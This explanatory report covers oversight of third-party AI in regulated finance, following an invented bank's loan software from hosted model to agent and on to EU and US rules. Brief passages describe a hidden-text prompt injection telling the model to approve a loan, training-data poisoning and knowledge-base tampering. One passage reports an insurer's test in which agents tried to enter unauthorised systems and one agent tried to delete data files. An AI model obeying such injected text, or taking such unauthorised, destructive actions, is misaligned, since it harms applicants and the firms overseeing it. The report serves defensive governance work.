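# Overseeing and validating AI that depends on outside suppliers and cloud services in regulated industries

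## Who supplies what in a regulated AI system

Regulators expect banks, insurers, hospitals and makers of medicines and medical devices to show that the systems they depend on are fit for the job. More and more of those systems contain artificial intelligence (AI), which often comes from outside companies. One company trains the underlying model, another runs it on its computers, and a third may turn it into a product. The *regulated firm*, meaning the bank or hospital that uses the system and answers for it, then has to show that a system it did not build is fit for the job. Much of the knowledge it needs is held by its *suppliers*, the outside companies whose model, hosting, data, software or tools the system relies on.

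The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, reports in its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that some internationally active banks are trying to close gaps in information and accountability that arise when they use suppliers' AI. The banks can see little of a supplier's training data or model details, or of what the supplier does with the bank's own data. They also remain answerable for what the AI does, even when somebody else built it.

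Ordinary business software follows rules that a programmer wrote, normally gives the same output for the same input, and traditionally changes only when the buyer installs a new version. A language model learns its behaviour from data and can give different answers to the same question. A supplier that runs the model can also change it without any action by the regulated firm.

### The example: a bank's loan software

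Take an invented bank that lends to households and small businesses. It has bought loan-assessment software from a software company. The software processes each application with its supporting papers and recommends approval, refusal or referral to the bank's staff. It handles 10,000 applications a month. The software company has no language model of its own (a language model is a program that learned from very large amounts of text how to produce text in reply), so its product calls one through a cloud platform.

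Four parties are involved. The bank is the regulated firm. The software company is the *system builder*, which turns a model into a product for a stated use. The cloud company is the *host*, which runs the model on its computers. The *model developer* is the company that trained the model. The model is a *hosted model* because it runs on a supplier's computers and the software reaches it over a network.

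Real banks already come close to this. The Financial Stability Board describes a medium-sized regional bank that uses generative AI to extract figures from small businesses' financial documents and draft the credit proposal. This cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The invented bank also lets the software recommend the outcome.

The bank has a contract only with the software company, which has its own contract with the host. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a system builder who buys access through a cloud platform may have no direct contract with the model developer. The bank is one step further removed from the developer.

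### One application, there and back

Suppose a self-employed carpenter applies to a bank for €15,000 and uploads two years of accounts. The bank supplies the form and the accounts to the AI system. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, also assigns ownership of this input to the bank, however the system runs.

The software company's program then assembles a message for the model from standing instructions ("assess this application against the policy below"), the carpenter's accounts as text, and a few passages it has looked up in the bank's lending policy. *Retrieval* means looking up documents at the moment of use and sending them with the question. For a finished product like this one, CoSAI makes the software company responsible for the instructions and the retrieved documents. Its responsibility for the documents fits a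 little awkwardly here, since the bank wrote the lending policy. A sensible contract would make the software company responsible for fetching the right passage and the bank responsible for keeping it up to date.

The message travels over the network to the host, which checks that the software company's account has permission, then runs the model. The model developer supplied the model and its built-in safeguards, and owns both in every arrangement that CoSAI lists. The model generates its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random, which is one reason two runs can differ. The host returns the answer to the software company's program, which checks the format and displays a line on a loan officer's screen: "Refer to staff, income fell by 40% in the second year." The bank then makes the decision.

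The cloud host's terms determine who can read a loan applicant's financial records. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs other companies' models on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that its own staff operate and the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to the logs, the prompts or the model's answers. A developer may therefore never see any of the loan applications its model has processed.

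These terms can change within months. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* page described a setting that customers needed for certain models and that let AWS keep their data and share it with model developers. By November, AWS had relabelled the setting as legacy and stated that it shares no content with developers. Some developers now require review by AWS itself. Under the November version of the page, AWS keeps messages and answers for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may have people review them, unless the customer qualifies for an exemption. AWS retains nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

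In the example, the software company holds the account with the host. If it moved its product from the older model to a newer one, it would have to turn on the review setting, and the cloud company's staff could then read the carpenter's accounts. The bank would find out only if the software company told it.

Ownership of the parts matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a loan applicant hides white text in a document that tells the model to recommend approval. This is called prompt injection, and CoSAI works through a similar attack on a customer chatbot. Applying its reasoning to the loan software, the model developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such text and for documenting the weakness. The host is responsible for keeping customers' systems separate from one another. The software company should have checked the input and limited what the model could reach,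 and the bank should have decided which data the software may use and prepared an incident plan. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, which is useful when writing contracts. It leaves the consequences of failure to those contracts and to the law, which may divide responsibility differently, and the bank's regulator will look to the bank first regardless.

### What each party knows

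| Party | Its part of the system | What it knows that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Bank (regulated firm) | Applications, lending policy, final decision | Who its applicants are, which borrowers later repaid, what staff do with a recommendation |
| Software company (system builder) | Instructions, retrieval, checks on the answer | How the parts work together, which designs it tried and dropped, how the product does at other banks |
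| Cloud company (host) | Computers, network access, permissions | Its own logs, faults and outages, how it has configured the service |
| Model developer | The trained model and its built-in safeguards | Training data and methods, weaknesses found in testing, planned changes |

Schnurr stresses that each side lacks information the other has. The developer built its model for a huge range of uses and may not know that a loan product calls it. It does not know the bank's lending policy, its appetite for risk or the local rules on credit. It also never learns whether the borrower repaid, which is the most telling fact about any credit decision. The bank records this months or years later, and there is no reason for it to reach the developer.

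The bank sees only the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. It cannot tell how many small traders' accounts the training data contained, whether the developer's tests found problems with scanned tables, or whether a replacement model is due next month. Suppliers have some defensible reasons for withholding this information. Schnurr mentions trade secrets and the risk that details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but says the principles of managing model risk still apply.

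The gap does most damage when a risk is visible only to someone who knows what both the developer and the bank know. Suppose the developer has found that its model misreads tables with merged cells, and the bank knows that a fifth of its applicants, 2,000 people a month, send payslips laid out that way. Neither fact is alarming alone, and someone who knows only one has little reason to look for the error. The software company between them could connect the two facts if the developer published the weakness and the bank thought to mention its payslips.

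### Validation, monitoring and human oversight

A regulated firm has three different jobs to do with a system like this, and people often confuse them. The Federal Reserve has workable definitions for two of them, but its guidance excludes generative AI, the kind in the example, so only the ideas apply here.

*Validation* is documented testing and analysis that shows whether a system is fit for its stated use and what its limits are. It generally comes before first use. The bank might run 2,000 old applications through the software and compare the recommendations with how the loans turned out. Past refusals can't be checked this way, since nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. Because outputs vary, the bank should also run some applications several times, hours or days apart, a check that the Financial Stability Board describes for a document-summarising system. If the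 software approves the carpenter's application on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, the bank has found an important inconsistency without needing any repayment records.

*Monitoring* is repeated measurement after release to see whether the validated performance still holds. Suppose the software refers about 1,200 applications a month to staff, and that rises to 1,900 while the mix of applicants stays the same. The bank cannot identify the cause from the number alone. It may have changed its application form, or a supplier may have changed the model.

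*Human oversight* means that people with the knowledge, authority and time to act can check, correct or stop the system. The Financial Stability Board adds that these people need an incentive to intervene, and contrasts such oversight with box-ticking. In the example, a loan officer opens a recommended refusal, notices that the software treated maternity pay as a permanent fall in income, and overturns the recommendation.

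Validation and monitoring measure rates over hundreds or thousands of cases, while the officer mostly handles one case at a time. Software that gets 1% of applications wrong might well pass validation, but at this bank it would misjudge 100 people every month. The officer can correct some of those mistakes, but she would struggle to notice that refusals of carpenters have doubled since the spring.

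### What counts as evidence

Evidence here means records that someone other than their author can check. CoSAI sorts them into policies and approvals, technical documents, operating records, assessments, and statements from outside auditors. For the loan software, five kinds of record matter most.

Design documents describe what a system is for and how it was built. The model developer usually provides a model card, which covers the model's data, intended uses and known limits. The software company should have its own design documents, including the standing instructions it sends with every application. The Financial Stability Board finds that model cards are generally not tailored to finance and may give no guidance on integrating a model safely into a bank.

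Good test results at one level do not guarantee good results at the next. The developer measures general abilities and attacks its own model to find weaknesses (red-teaming). The software company tests the finished product, probably on sample applications. Neither can tell how the system does on this bank's applicants, so the bank, or someone working with its data, has to test that.

Logs are the dated records that software writes as it runs. An investigator reconstructing the carpenter's case would want the bank's record of the decision, the software company's record of the assembled message and the answer, and the host's record of the request. Schnurr observes that a builder who reaches a model over a network typically has no access to the supplier's logs, so some of these records may be unavailable from the start.

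A change notice tells customers that a supplier has changed something or is about to. The Financial Stability Board warns that suppliers may change an underlying model without adequate notice. A bank's validation file, however careful, would then describe an earlier version of the system.

Outside auditors supply certificates and audit reports. A SOC 2 Type II report covers a service company's controls, such as those on security, over a period of months. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and certification requires a third-party audit. Both concern how a company runs itself, so a host could have both even if the loan software misjudged applicants.

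CoSAI suggests that customers require model developers to provide at least model cards, documents on the training data, bias evaluations, red-team results and an inventory of software components. For hosts, the suggested minimum is a SOC 2 Type II report, a summary of attempts to break in and commitments on handling incidents. A supplier may not give all this to a mid-sized bank that is two contracts away. In that case, the Financial Stability Board says the bank should use *compensating controls*, measures that make up for evidence it cannot obtain: more testing before launch, a narrower use at first and closer human review. The Board calls these "sub-optimal", and if they cannot bring the risk within the bank's limits, the bank may decide not to use the system.

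## Five ways to use an outside model, and who controls what in each

How much a bank can find out about its loan software depends largely on how the software connects to the model. The same model could run on the bank's own computers, where no outsider can alter it, or on a supplier's computers, where the supplier might replace it and tell the bank days later.

Some internationally active banks already sort outside AI along these lines, according to the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft. Among other patterns, they distinguish AI they customise (by training it further, for example), AI they use as supplied, including software that the supplier runs for them, and AI embedded in a wider product. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version came out in October with revisions on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party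 risks, and that the practices in it are voluntary.

The banks' sorting is handy for procurement, because it catches AI that arrives inside a product nobody bought for its AI. It is too coarse for deciding how to test. AI taken as it comes might be a model that the supplier has promised not to touch until next summer, or one that it may alter tonight. A finer division, by who controls the system after launch, gives five arrangements:

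1. The bank downloads the model's *weights*, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its answers, and runs them on computers it controls.
2. The software calls a *pinned version* of a hosted model: a named, dated release that the supplier undertakes not to replace until a stated retirement date.
3. The software calls a hosted model, or contains an AI feature, that the supplier updates whenever it likes.
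4. The bank or the software company adds the bank's own data to a hosted model, through retrieval or through *fine-tuning*, which means further training of an existing model on additional data.
5. The software is an *agent*, an AI system that takes several steps by itself and calls outside software tools as it goes.

One product can combine several of these. The loan software already draws on the bank's own data when it looks up passages in the lending policy, and the software company could also pin the model version.

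### Who can change it, inspect it, log it and stop it

| Arrangement | Who can change its behaviour | Who can inspect it | Who holds the logs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The bank | The bank can examine the weights, but usually only the developer knows the training data | The bank | The bank |
| Pinned version | The software company, through its instructions; the supplier, once the retirement date arrives | The developer; everyone else can only test it from outside | The software company and the host | The bank, the software company or the host |
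| Updated at will | The supplier, at any time | The developer; the bank may not even know which version answered | Mostly the supplier | The supplier; the bank, if it can switch the feature off or drop the product |
| Bank's own data added | Whoever controls the hosted model, and anyone who edits the documents or training examples | The bank can inspect its own data, but not the model | The host, and whoever runs the retrieval | The bank can withdraw a document or stop using the product; the supplier can withdraw the model |
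| Agent with outside tools | The bank, the software company, the model's supplier and the owner of every tool | Nobody can inspect the whole | The agent's operator and each tool's owner hold separate pieces | The bank can halt the agent, but may be unable to undo what it has done |

Pinning a model version keeps the model fixed, but the parts around it may still change. The software company can rewrite its standing instructions to the model the same day, and the bank should ask whether the supplier's promise also covers the safety filters and the software that runs the model.

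The bank's power to stop the software is also limited in practice by how many applications its staff can handle. They normally deal with about 1,200 referred applications a month. If the bank switches the software off, they have to deal with all 10,000, roughly eight times as many, and a manager who knows this will be slow to switch it off. The Financial Stability Board suggests that exit plans for important uses may include another supplier or the ability to carry on manually. To process loans manually, the bank would need to work out beforehand how many applications staff could handle in a week and which ones could wait.

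### Running the weights in-house

To depend less on the supplier, the bank can download the model's weights and run the model on machines it controls. Nobody outside can then change the model overnight, the carpenter's accounts stay on those machines, and the bank keeps every log. If he complains next year, the bank can run his application again on exactly the same model. It can also carry out tests that a hosted service rarely permits, such as examining the model's internal calculations while it processes his accounts.

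But the weights are billions of numbers, with no list of the documents that produced them, so the bank still cannot tell how many small traders' accounts the developer used or whether the developer had any right to the personal data in them. The Financial Stability Board warns that third-party models in general may have been trained on unlawfully processed data, and that a firm without the dataset may struggle to detect unacceptable bias. An attacker may also have slipped false or biased examples into the training data (poisoning), in which case the weights the bank preserves would still contain the damage.

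Looking inside the model is of limited help. The Board distinguishes transparency, which is how much information people receive about a model, from explainability, which is how far humans can understand how it gets from input to output. A bank can have a lot of information about a model and still understand little about how it produces its outputs. Even the developer may be unable to explain why a particular set of accounts led to a refusal.

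The banks in the Board's case study treat "open source" as a range, from fully open-source models through open-weights models to models with restricted-use licences, and they adjust their checks accordingly. A typical open-weights release gives the bank the model's weights but little information about its training data. Some developers also publish the training data, which fills much of that gap if the bank employs people who can search it. A restricted licence might forbid the bank's intended use, so a lawyer should read it before anyone starts testing.

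The bank also takes over the host's job of securing the machines, installing security fixes and providing enough computing power for the busiest day of the month. If it rents the machines, an outage at the rental supplier can still stop the loan software. The developer may not know who has downloaded its model, so it may be unable to notify the bank directly when it discovers a weakness.

Validation therefore needs everything a hosted model would need, plus checks that the downloaded file is the genuine release and that the bank has installed it properly. For oversight, the bank should name someone who approves any new weights and can switch the model off. Someone at the bank also has to follow the developer's announcements and tell the loan officers about weaknesses that affect them, because nobody else will.

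A bank that runs the weights itself controls changes to the model and holds the logs. It still doesn't know what data the model was trained on, which was one of its main worries. A bank that mostly fears sudden changes could get much of the same protection from a pinned version, at least until the supplier retires it.

### From a pinned version to one that changes at will

With a pinned version, the bank's validation applies to a specific configuration. The file can name the model release, the software company's instructions and the settings, and the bank can check periodically that these are still in use. For generative AI, the Financial Stability Board suggests tracking successive versions of the instructions and keeping earlier configurations so that the firm can restore them. The contract should require the software company to tell the bank before changing the release, instructions or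 settings. Loan officers also need to know the version's weak spots, such as payslips with merged cells, and when the supplier will retire it.

Now suppose the software company stops pinning the model version, because the supplier's newest model is cheaper and the company would rather not manage upgrades. The bank finished its tests in January. On 3 March the supplier replaces the model without telling anyone, and the bank notices on 17 March, after a run of complaints. At about 330 applications a day, a version the bank never tested has by then handled some 4,700 applicants. The bank has no evidence yet that the new model is better than the old one, though it may well be.

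If the bank stops pinning the model version, it also has to detect unannounced changes. It could run a fixed set of test applications every night and investigate when more answers change than chance would explain. A change large enough to show up in these tests would then affect about a day's applications before somebody looked into it.

The loan officers' work also changes. An officer who learned in February that the software misjudges maternity pay may find in March that it handles maternity pay correctly but misjudges seasonal income. She needs a warning that her experience may be out of date, and somebody at the bank needs the authority to suspend the software before the supplier has found the cause. The Board notes that returning to the previous version can be difficult or impossible for some AI. Where a supplier controls rollback, it says firms should secure timely information by contract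 and add compensating controls. It also suggests asking, before buying, how much human oversight the supplier exercises when it releases an update.

An AI feature can also appear in software that the bank has owned for years. For example, an update to the bank's document viewer might put an AI summary above every set of accounts. The bank has not bought or validated any new AI, but within a week the officers could be reading the summary and skipping the accounts. The banks in the Board's case study check suppliers' release notes for unapproved new AI features. Suppliers may not list every feature in those notes, so it makes sense to ask the officers about new features too.

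The supplier may be unable to say what changed. Schnurr describes three supply chains for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, a category that includes software for judging people's creditworthiness. In the simplest, a company builds its system on a general-purpose product that may itself contain another company's model. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, uses OpenAI's GPT model, whereas OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model inside it. When different companies make the product and the model, the product's maker may lack full information about the model, so a bank that asks only that maker may not find out what changed.

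### Adding the bank's own data

A bank that adds its own data regains some control, because it can read every document the software retrieves and every example the bank supplies for fine-tuning. But adding data also gives the bank a new way to change the system by accident.

Suppose the bank's policy team raises the minimum trading history in the lending policy from one year to three on a Thursday. The carpenter has two years of accounts. The software would have approved him on Wednesday but recommends refusal on Friday, although the model and the instructions are the same. If the bank meant to make the change, the software is working as it should, but if somebody uploaded a draft by mistake, the bank is turning people away under a policy it never adopted.

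In fine-tuning, the examples alter the model itself. If the bank trains the model on 5,000 past decisions by officers who were unusually strict with the self-employed, the model may be unusually strict with them too. The bank can delete a faulty document from retrieval in a minute, but it usually has to retrain the model to remove the effect of faulty examples. When the supplier retires the underlying model, the bank has to fine-tune another one and validate the result.

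Schnurr's cloud-based supply chain has all of these parts: a model that a customer reaches through a cloud platform, fine-tuning on the customer's data or a specialist supplier's, and retrieval from internal and external sources. He observes that fine-tuning may happen only once, while the documents for retrieval may change all the time. A single validation date can't cover both, so the bank needs one test when it fine-tunes the model and a smaller one whenever somebody changes an important document.

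Firms use retrieval because it narrows what a model is likely to produce. In one of the Financial Stability Board's examples, a large insurer uses an outside language model to help staff with the initial processing of claims, and has it draw on the insurer's own documents to reduce invented answers. The insurer still limits the tool to some of its claims staff, requires a qualified person to check each output, sends nothing directly to customers and tests further before any expansion. These precautions seem about right, because a model given the correct policy document can still misinterpret it.

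The validation file should therefore record the source and date of the documents and training examples, and the logs should show which passages the software retrieved for each application. The people who maintain the lending policy now help oversee the system, possibly without knowing it. They need to know that an edit can change hundreds of recommendations by the next morning, and loan officers need to know when an edit is made. Access to the documents also matters because the Board warns that attackers can plant malicious text in an agent's knowledge base and influence its behaviour over time.

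### Turning the loan software into an agent

Suppose the software company next turns its product into an agent. For the carpenter's application, it now searches the national company register, asks an outside service to confirm his address, looks for his business on the web and emails him to request a missing bank statement. Before, the software could only show an officer a line of text, which she could overrule. Now the carpenter has read the email by the time she sees it, so she can't stop it.

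This move adds a duty to limit in advance what the software may do and to record what it does. The Financial Stability Board suggests giving each agent only the access its task requires, prohibiting some actions and requiring human approval for others. It also suggests recording the tools and data the agent used, its stated reasoning at each decision point and the final outcome. A reviewer can use these records to spot an agent that has begun searching customer files it doesn't need. Some banks' AI inventories already list the tools each agent can access, and a few banks review and approve individual agents for use within fixed boundaries.

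Validation has to cover the steps as well as the final recommendation. Suppose the agent takes ten steps per application and gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, it gets all ten right only about 90% of the time, so roughly 960 of the month's 10,000 applications contain at least one wrong step. Many of these errors will be harmless, but a bank that checks only recommendations could miss a letter sent to the wrong address, or a correct recommendation that the agent reached by opening somebody else's file. The Board notes that an agent can take hundreds of steps and go wrong at any of them.

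Tests should include attempts to mislead the agent. DIGIT reports a case from the Board's final version in which a large life insurance company found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

A narrower design can work well. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to block them. The bank's fraud team must approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the Board credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier. The bank processes millions of payments a day, far too many for people to check, so staff review the few proposed rules that would affect all of them.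 In the loan software, the equivalent point for a human decision is just before the agent contacts an applicant or submits a recommendation.

The bank also needs several ways to stop the agent. The Board describes controls that range from shutting it down completely to gradually returning the work to people. The bank might withdraw the agent's permission to send email but let it keep reading accounts. The carpenter should know that software wrote the email asking for his bank statement, and he should know how to reach a person if the request makes no sense.

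### Dividing the duties on paper

The loan software now depends on so many companies that the bank needs a written division of labour. This is usually a shared responsibility model like CoSAI's, which has separate specifications for finished AI software, platforms that customers build on, and rented computing infrastructure. A bank that runs downloaded weights on rented machines uses infrastructure and takes on most of the work. The bank in the example buys finished software, while the software company builds on a platform. If this bank copied the platform specification into its contract, it would take on duties that only the software company can perform.

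The UK has a version made for finance, the AI Shared Responsibility Model from the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a forum of public authorities and financial firms. The Financial Stability Board cites it as an example of a tool aimed at the financial sector. CMORG's AI Taskforce began work in 2024 after concerns that the rapid adoption of generative AI was creating risks across the sector. According to UK Finance's *AI Baseline Guidance Review*, an immediate priority for the taskforce was to review existing guidance on those risks and draw from it a common view of good practice for financial firms.

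A division of duties is useful when each party has accepted its share. It can give the bank grounds to demand a change notice from the software company, or show that the bank forgot to appoint anyone to read the notices. The operator of the company register that the loan agent consults has accepted no duties, and probably doesn't know that the bank's software consults it.

### Tools whose owners do not know

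The carpenter is self-employed and has no company, so a search of the register correctly finds nothing. Suppose the register's website has always returned a blank page in such cases, and the agent has always ignored it. The website's owner then sensibly replaces the blank page with a friendlier one that reads "No valid registration found." The agent treats this as a warning sign and starts recommending refusal for sole traders, even though the bank has changed nothing and the pinned model is the same.

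Outside tools are the hardest part of the five arrangements to oversee because an agent may choose a web service only when it needs one, so the service might not appear on any list the bank checked before launch. With every other outside part, the bank can at least trace a chain of contracts, even if the model developer is at the far end of it. In the most complicated supply chain Schnurr describes, an agent calls outside services while it runs. He notes that the connection may exist only at that moment, and that the service's owner may not know the service is part of a high-risk system. An owner who doesn't know about the bank can't warn it of changes, keep logs for it or answer its questions.

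The agent may also consist of several agents. Schnurr gives the example of a financial adviser that combines separate agents for data analysis, trading analysis, execution and risk evaluation. Each may use its own model, and together they may behave in ways that none of them showed when tested alone. The bank could reasonably start by testing the four separately, but it won't know much about the product it is using until it tests the combination.

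The AI Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, but Schnurr thinks such an agreement is hard to get from a web service that an agent calls on the spot. The Act exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components, but a free website is rarely open source, so he leaves open whether the exemption could apply. He proposes that a supplier should have to help the provider only if the two have a direct contract covering that system. Otherwise, he argues, rules meant for high-risk AI would spread to ordinary digital services.

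Schnurr has a point, since nobody can sensibly ask a public register to write documentation for every bank whose software visits it. A narrow duty would also benefit large technology companies. The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that some of its members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported, although the views are Schnurr's own. If regulators adopt his proposal, the register's owner will have no duty to the bank, and the bank will have to manage the whole risk itself.

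The bank can give the agent a fixed list of permitted tools and block the rest, so the testers at least know what to test. It can save each tool's response with the date, so an investigator can later see the exact words the agent received about the carpenter. It can also have the software pass an application to staff whenever a response arrives in an unfamiliar form. The Financial Stability Board similarly suggests limiting an agent's contact with outside systems until the firm is confident that the agent can handle it safely.

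For a tool that affects many decisions, the bank could go further and replace the live website with a paid data service under contract, or with a copy of the register downloaded each month. A monthly copy gives the bank a fixed version to test before the agent uses it. But the copy could be up to a month out of date, so a company that dissolved last week could still be listed as trading.

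## Which party the law holds responsible

The owner of the company register may owe the bank nothing, but someone has to be responsible when the loan software wrongly rejects the carpenter's application. Lawmakers have taken three main approaches. They can hold the bank responsible for the whole system, including the parts it didn't build. They can require suppliers to help the company that builds the system in certain ways. Or they can have public authorities supervise the largest suppliers directly. These approaches don't replace one another, and from December 2027 a bank in the EU could be subject to all three.

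### The bank answers for its suppliers

US bank regulators have traditionally made each bank responsible for overseeing its own suppliers, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025). The regulators' current guidance on models, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 26-2, follows that approach. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

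Suppose the bank in the example were American and bought a conventional credit-scoring formula from a vendor that keeps its code secret. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, it would still be sound practice for the bank to understand how the vendor designed the formula and what data it used, and to have its own staff or an outside party validate the formula.

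The guidance itself is not enforceable, and an examiner cannot criticise the bank merely for failing to follow it. The agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads the bank to break the law or engage in "unsafe or unsound practices", a long-standing legal standard in US banking. The OCC and FDIC issued a final rule on that standard in August 2026, as part of changes that, according to the OCC (2026), focus supervisors on the most significant risks. Wrongly refusing a few dozen sole traders would hardly endanger a large bank, so the carpenter's best protection in the US is probably fair-lending law, which binds the lender regardless of who wrote its software.

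The loan software in the example mostly falls outside SR 26-2, because the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. According to a footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. The guidance can cover only part of a product. If the language model reads the carpenter's income from his accounts and an ordinary scoring formula then uses that figure, the guidance covers the formula but not the model, which could give the formula a misread income.

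The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks banks and the public for comments and creates no duties. In early December, more than seven months later, the agencies appeared not to have issued it.

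Other authorities have partly filled the gap. By June, federal regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Federal agencies spent the year keeping agentic AI outside their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

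On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that mainly concerns generative and agentic AI. The OCC now uses the term "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers ordinary loan software. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic program that can make payments may need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Supplier risk is one of the framework's sixteen components. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm briefing, says the framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations for banks. An American bank using the loan software can therefore expect questions about its suppliers, but neither federal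 document gives it a binding list of requirements.

There are good reasons to hold the bank responsible for everything. The carpenter applied to the bank, has no contract with anyone else and could not name the company that trained the model. The bank chose to use software for lending, and only the bank learns which borrowers repaid. It also has capital to pay compensation and could lose its licence. If the law let the bank refer him to the software company, and the software company refer him to the host, he might spend years finding out whom to complain to.

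A bank can be responsible for understanding a model without having access to the facts it needs. SR 26-2 encourages the bank to understand a vendor's development data but does not require the vendor to describe them. Banks may also pay repeatedly for the same discovery. If 200 banks each spend €50,000 finding out that a model misreads tables with merged cells, they have spent €10 million on something the developer may already have known. A large bank might persuade the supplier to share its findings, but a small one will probably have to test from outside or do without the product.

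### What suppliers owe under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of the duties for a high-risk system on its *provider*, the company that places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. In the example, the provider is the software company, and the bank is the *deployer*, which uses the system under its own authority and has fewer duties. The loan software counts as high-risk because it assesses individuals, including the carpenter and other sole traders, but it would not if it assessed only limited companies.

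Article 25 of the Act determines when another firm becomes the provider and what help it can demand. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote parts of the article with effect from 27 July 2026. The online explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that much published guidance still describes the old text. The European Commission's *Article 25* page uses the consolidated version from EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, and marks new or amended passages.

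#### When the bank becomes the provider

A bank can become the provider without writing any software. The amended Article, which *Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* reproduces in full, lists three ways this can happen. The last three rows of the table show how each applies to the bank.

| What the bank does | Provider afterwards | What the original provider owes the bank under Article 25 |
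|---|---|---|
| Uses the loan software as sold | The software company | Nothing |
| Puts its own name on the loan software | The bank | Documentation, known failures and access for testing |
| Substantially modifies the loan software, which remains high-risk | The bank | The same |
| Turns a general office assistant into a tool for judging loan applicants | The bank | The same, unless the assistant's maker has clearly ruled out high-risk use |

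If the bank only puts its name on the software, it can agree by contract that the software company will carry out the provider's duties. The Article includes no such provision for the other two cases.

A bank could accidentally take on the provider's role if its loan officers start pasting accounts into a general office assistant and asking whether to lend, and the bank then adopts this as its normal procedure. The bank would have changed the assistant's purpose to one the Act treats as high-risk, so it would have to document and assess the system as though it had built it for lending. A hospital could take on the same role by using a general assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first, since emergency triage is also on the Act's high-risk list.

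It is harder to say when a modification is substantial. Under the Act, this is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. If the software company designed the product to work with each bank's lending policy, an ordinary edit to that policy probably doesn't count. Fine-tuning the model on 5,000 past decisions might, unless the software company had planned for it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. A bank that wants to fine-tune the model before the guidelines appear should ask the software company to confirm in writing whether its assessment covers the change.

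#### Documentation, known failures and access for testing

When the bank takes over as provider, the original provider steps out of that role for the system in question. It must still cooperate closely with the bank. The 2024 text already required it to share necessary information and to give reasonable technical access and other help. The European Union has now added three specific items, which apply where relevant:

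- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The duty to report known failures could make a big difference to the carpenter. If the software company knew that its product misread payslips with merged cells, it would have to tell a bank that had taken over as provider, even if the bank hadn't thought to ask. But the company only has to report failures it knows about, so a company that tests very little will have little to report. Access for testing partly makes up for this, because the bank can look for failures itself.

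The exemption for general products is wide. The maker of the office assistant owes the bank none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, and one sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The bank would then have all of a provider's duties and no right under Article 25 to help from the maker. The exemption makes some sense here because the maker never offered its product for lending, but much less for loan software, which was already high-risk when the company sold it.

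The Article also protects trade secrets and other confidential business information. This protection applies to the original provider's duty to help and to a separate rule for product manufacturers. It does not extend to the paragraph on suppliers' written agreements, although suppliers can presumably still rely on ordinary trade-secret law. How a firm can receive confidential evidence without exposing it depends on the contracts discussed in the next section.

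#### The written agreement with suppliers

Usually, the bank uses the software as sold, and the software company remains the provider. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply parts of it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2024 text listed suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The amendment adds suppliers of AI models, so the model inside the loan software is clearly covered.

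In the example, the agreement could require the model's supplier to report newly discovered weaknesses in reading tables, or to let the software company test a replacement model before it goes live. The bank is not a party to this agreement. If the supplier reports the merged-cell problem to the software company, Article 25 does not require anyone to pass the report on to the bank. The provider must give deployers instructions that cover the system's known limitations, but the bank would still benefit from asking for a copy of any report that affects its applicants.

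It is also unclear who has to sign, because the software company may have no direct contract with the model developer. The Article refers to the third party that "supplies" the model, which could mean the host that sells access to it or the developer that trained it. A sensible reading would require the host to obtain what it needs from the developer, but the text does not state this. Schnurr's proposal to limit the duty to companies with a direct contract would exempt a developer that has no such contract.

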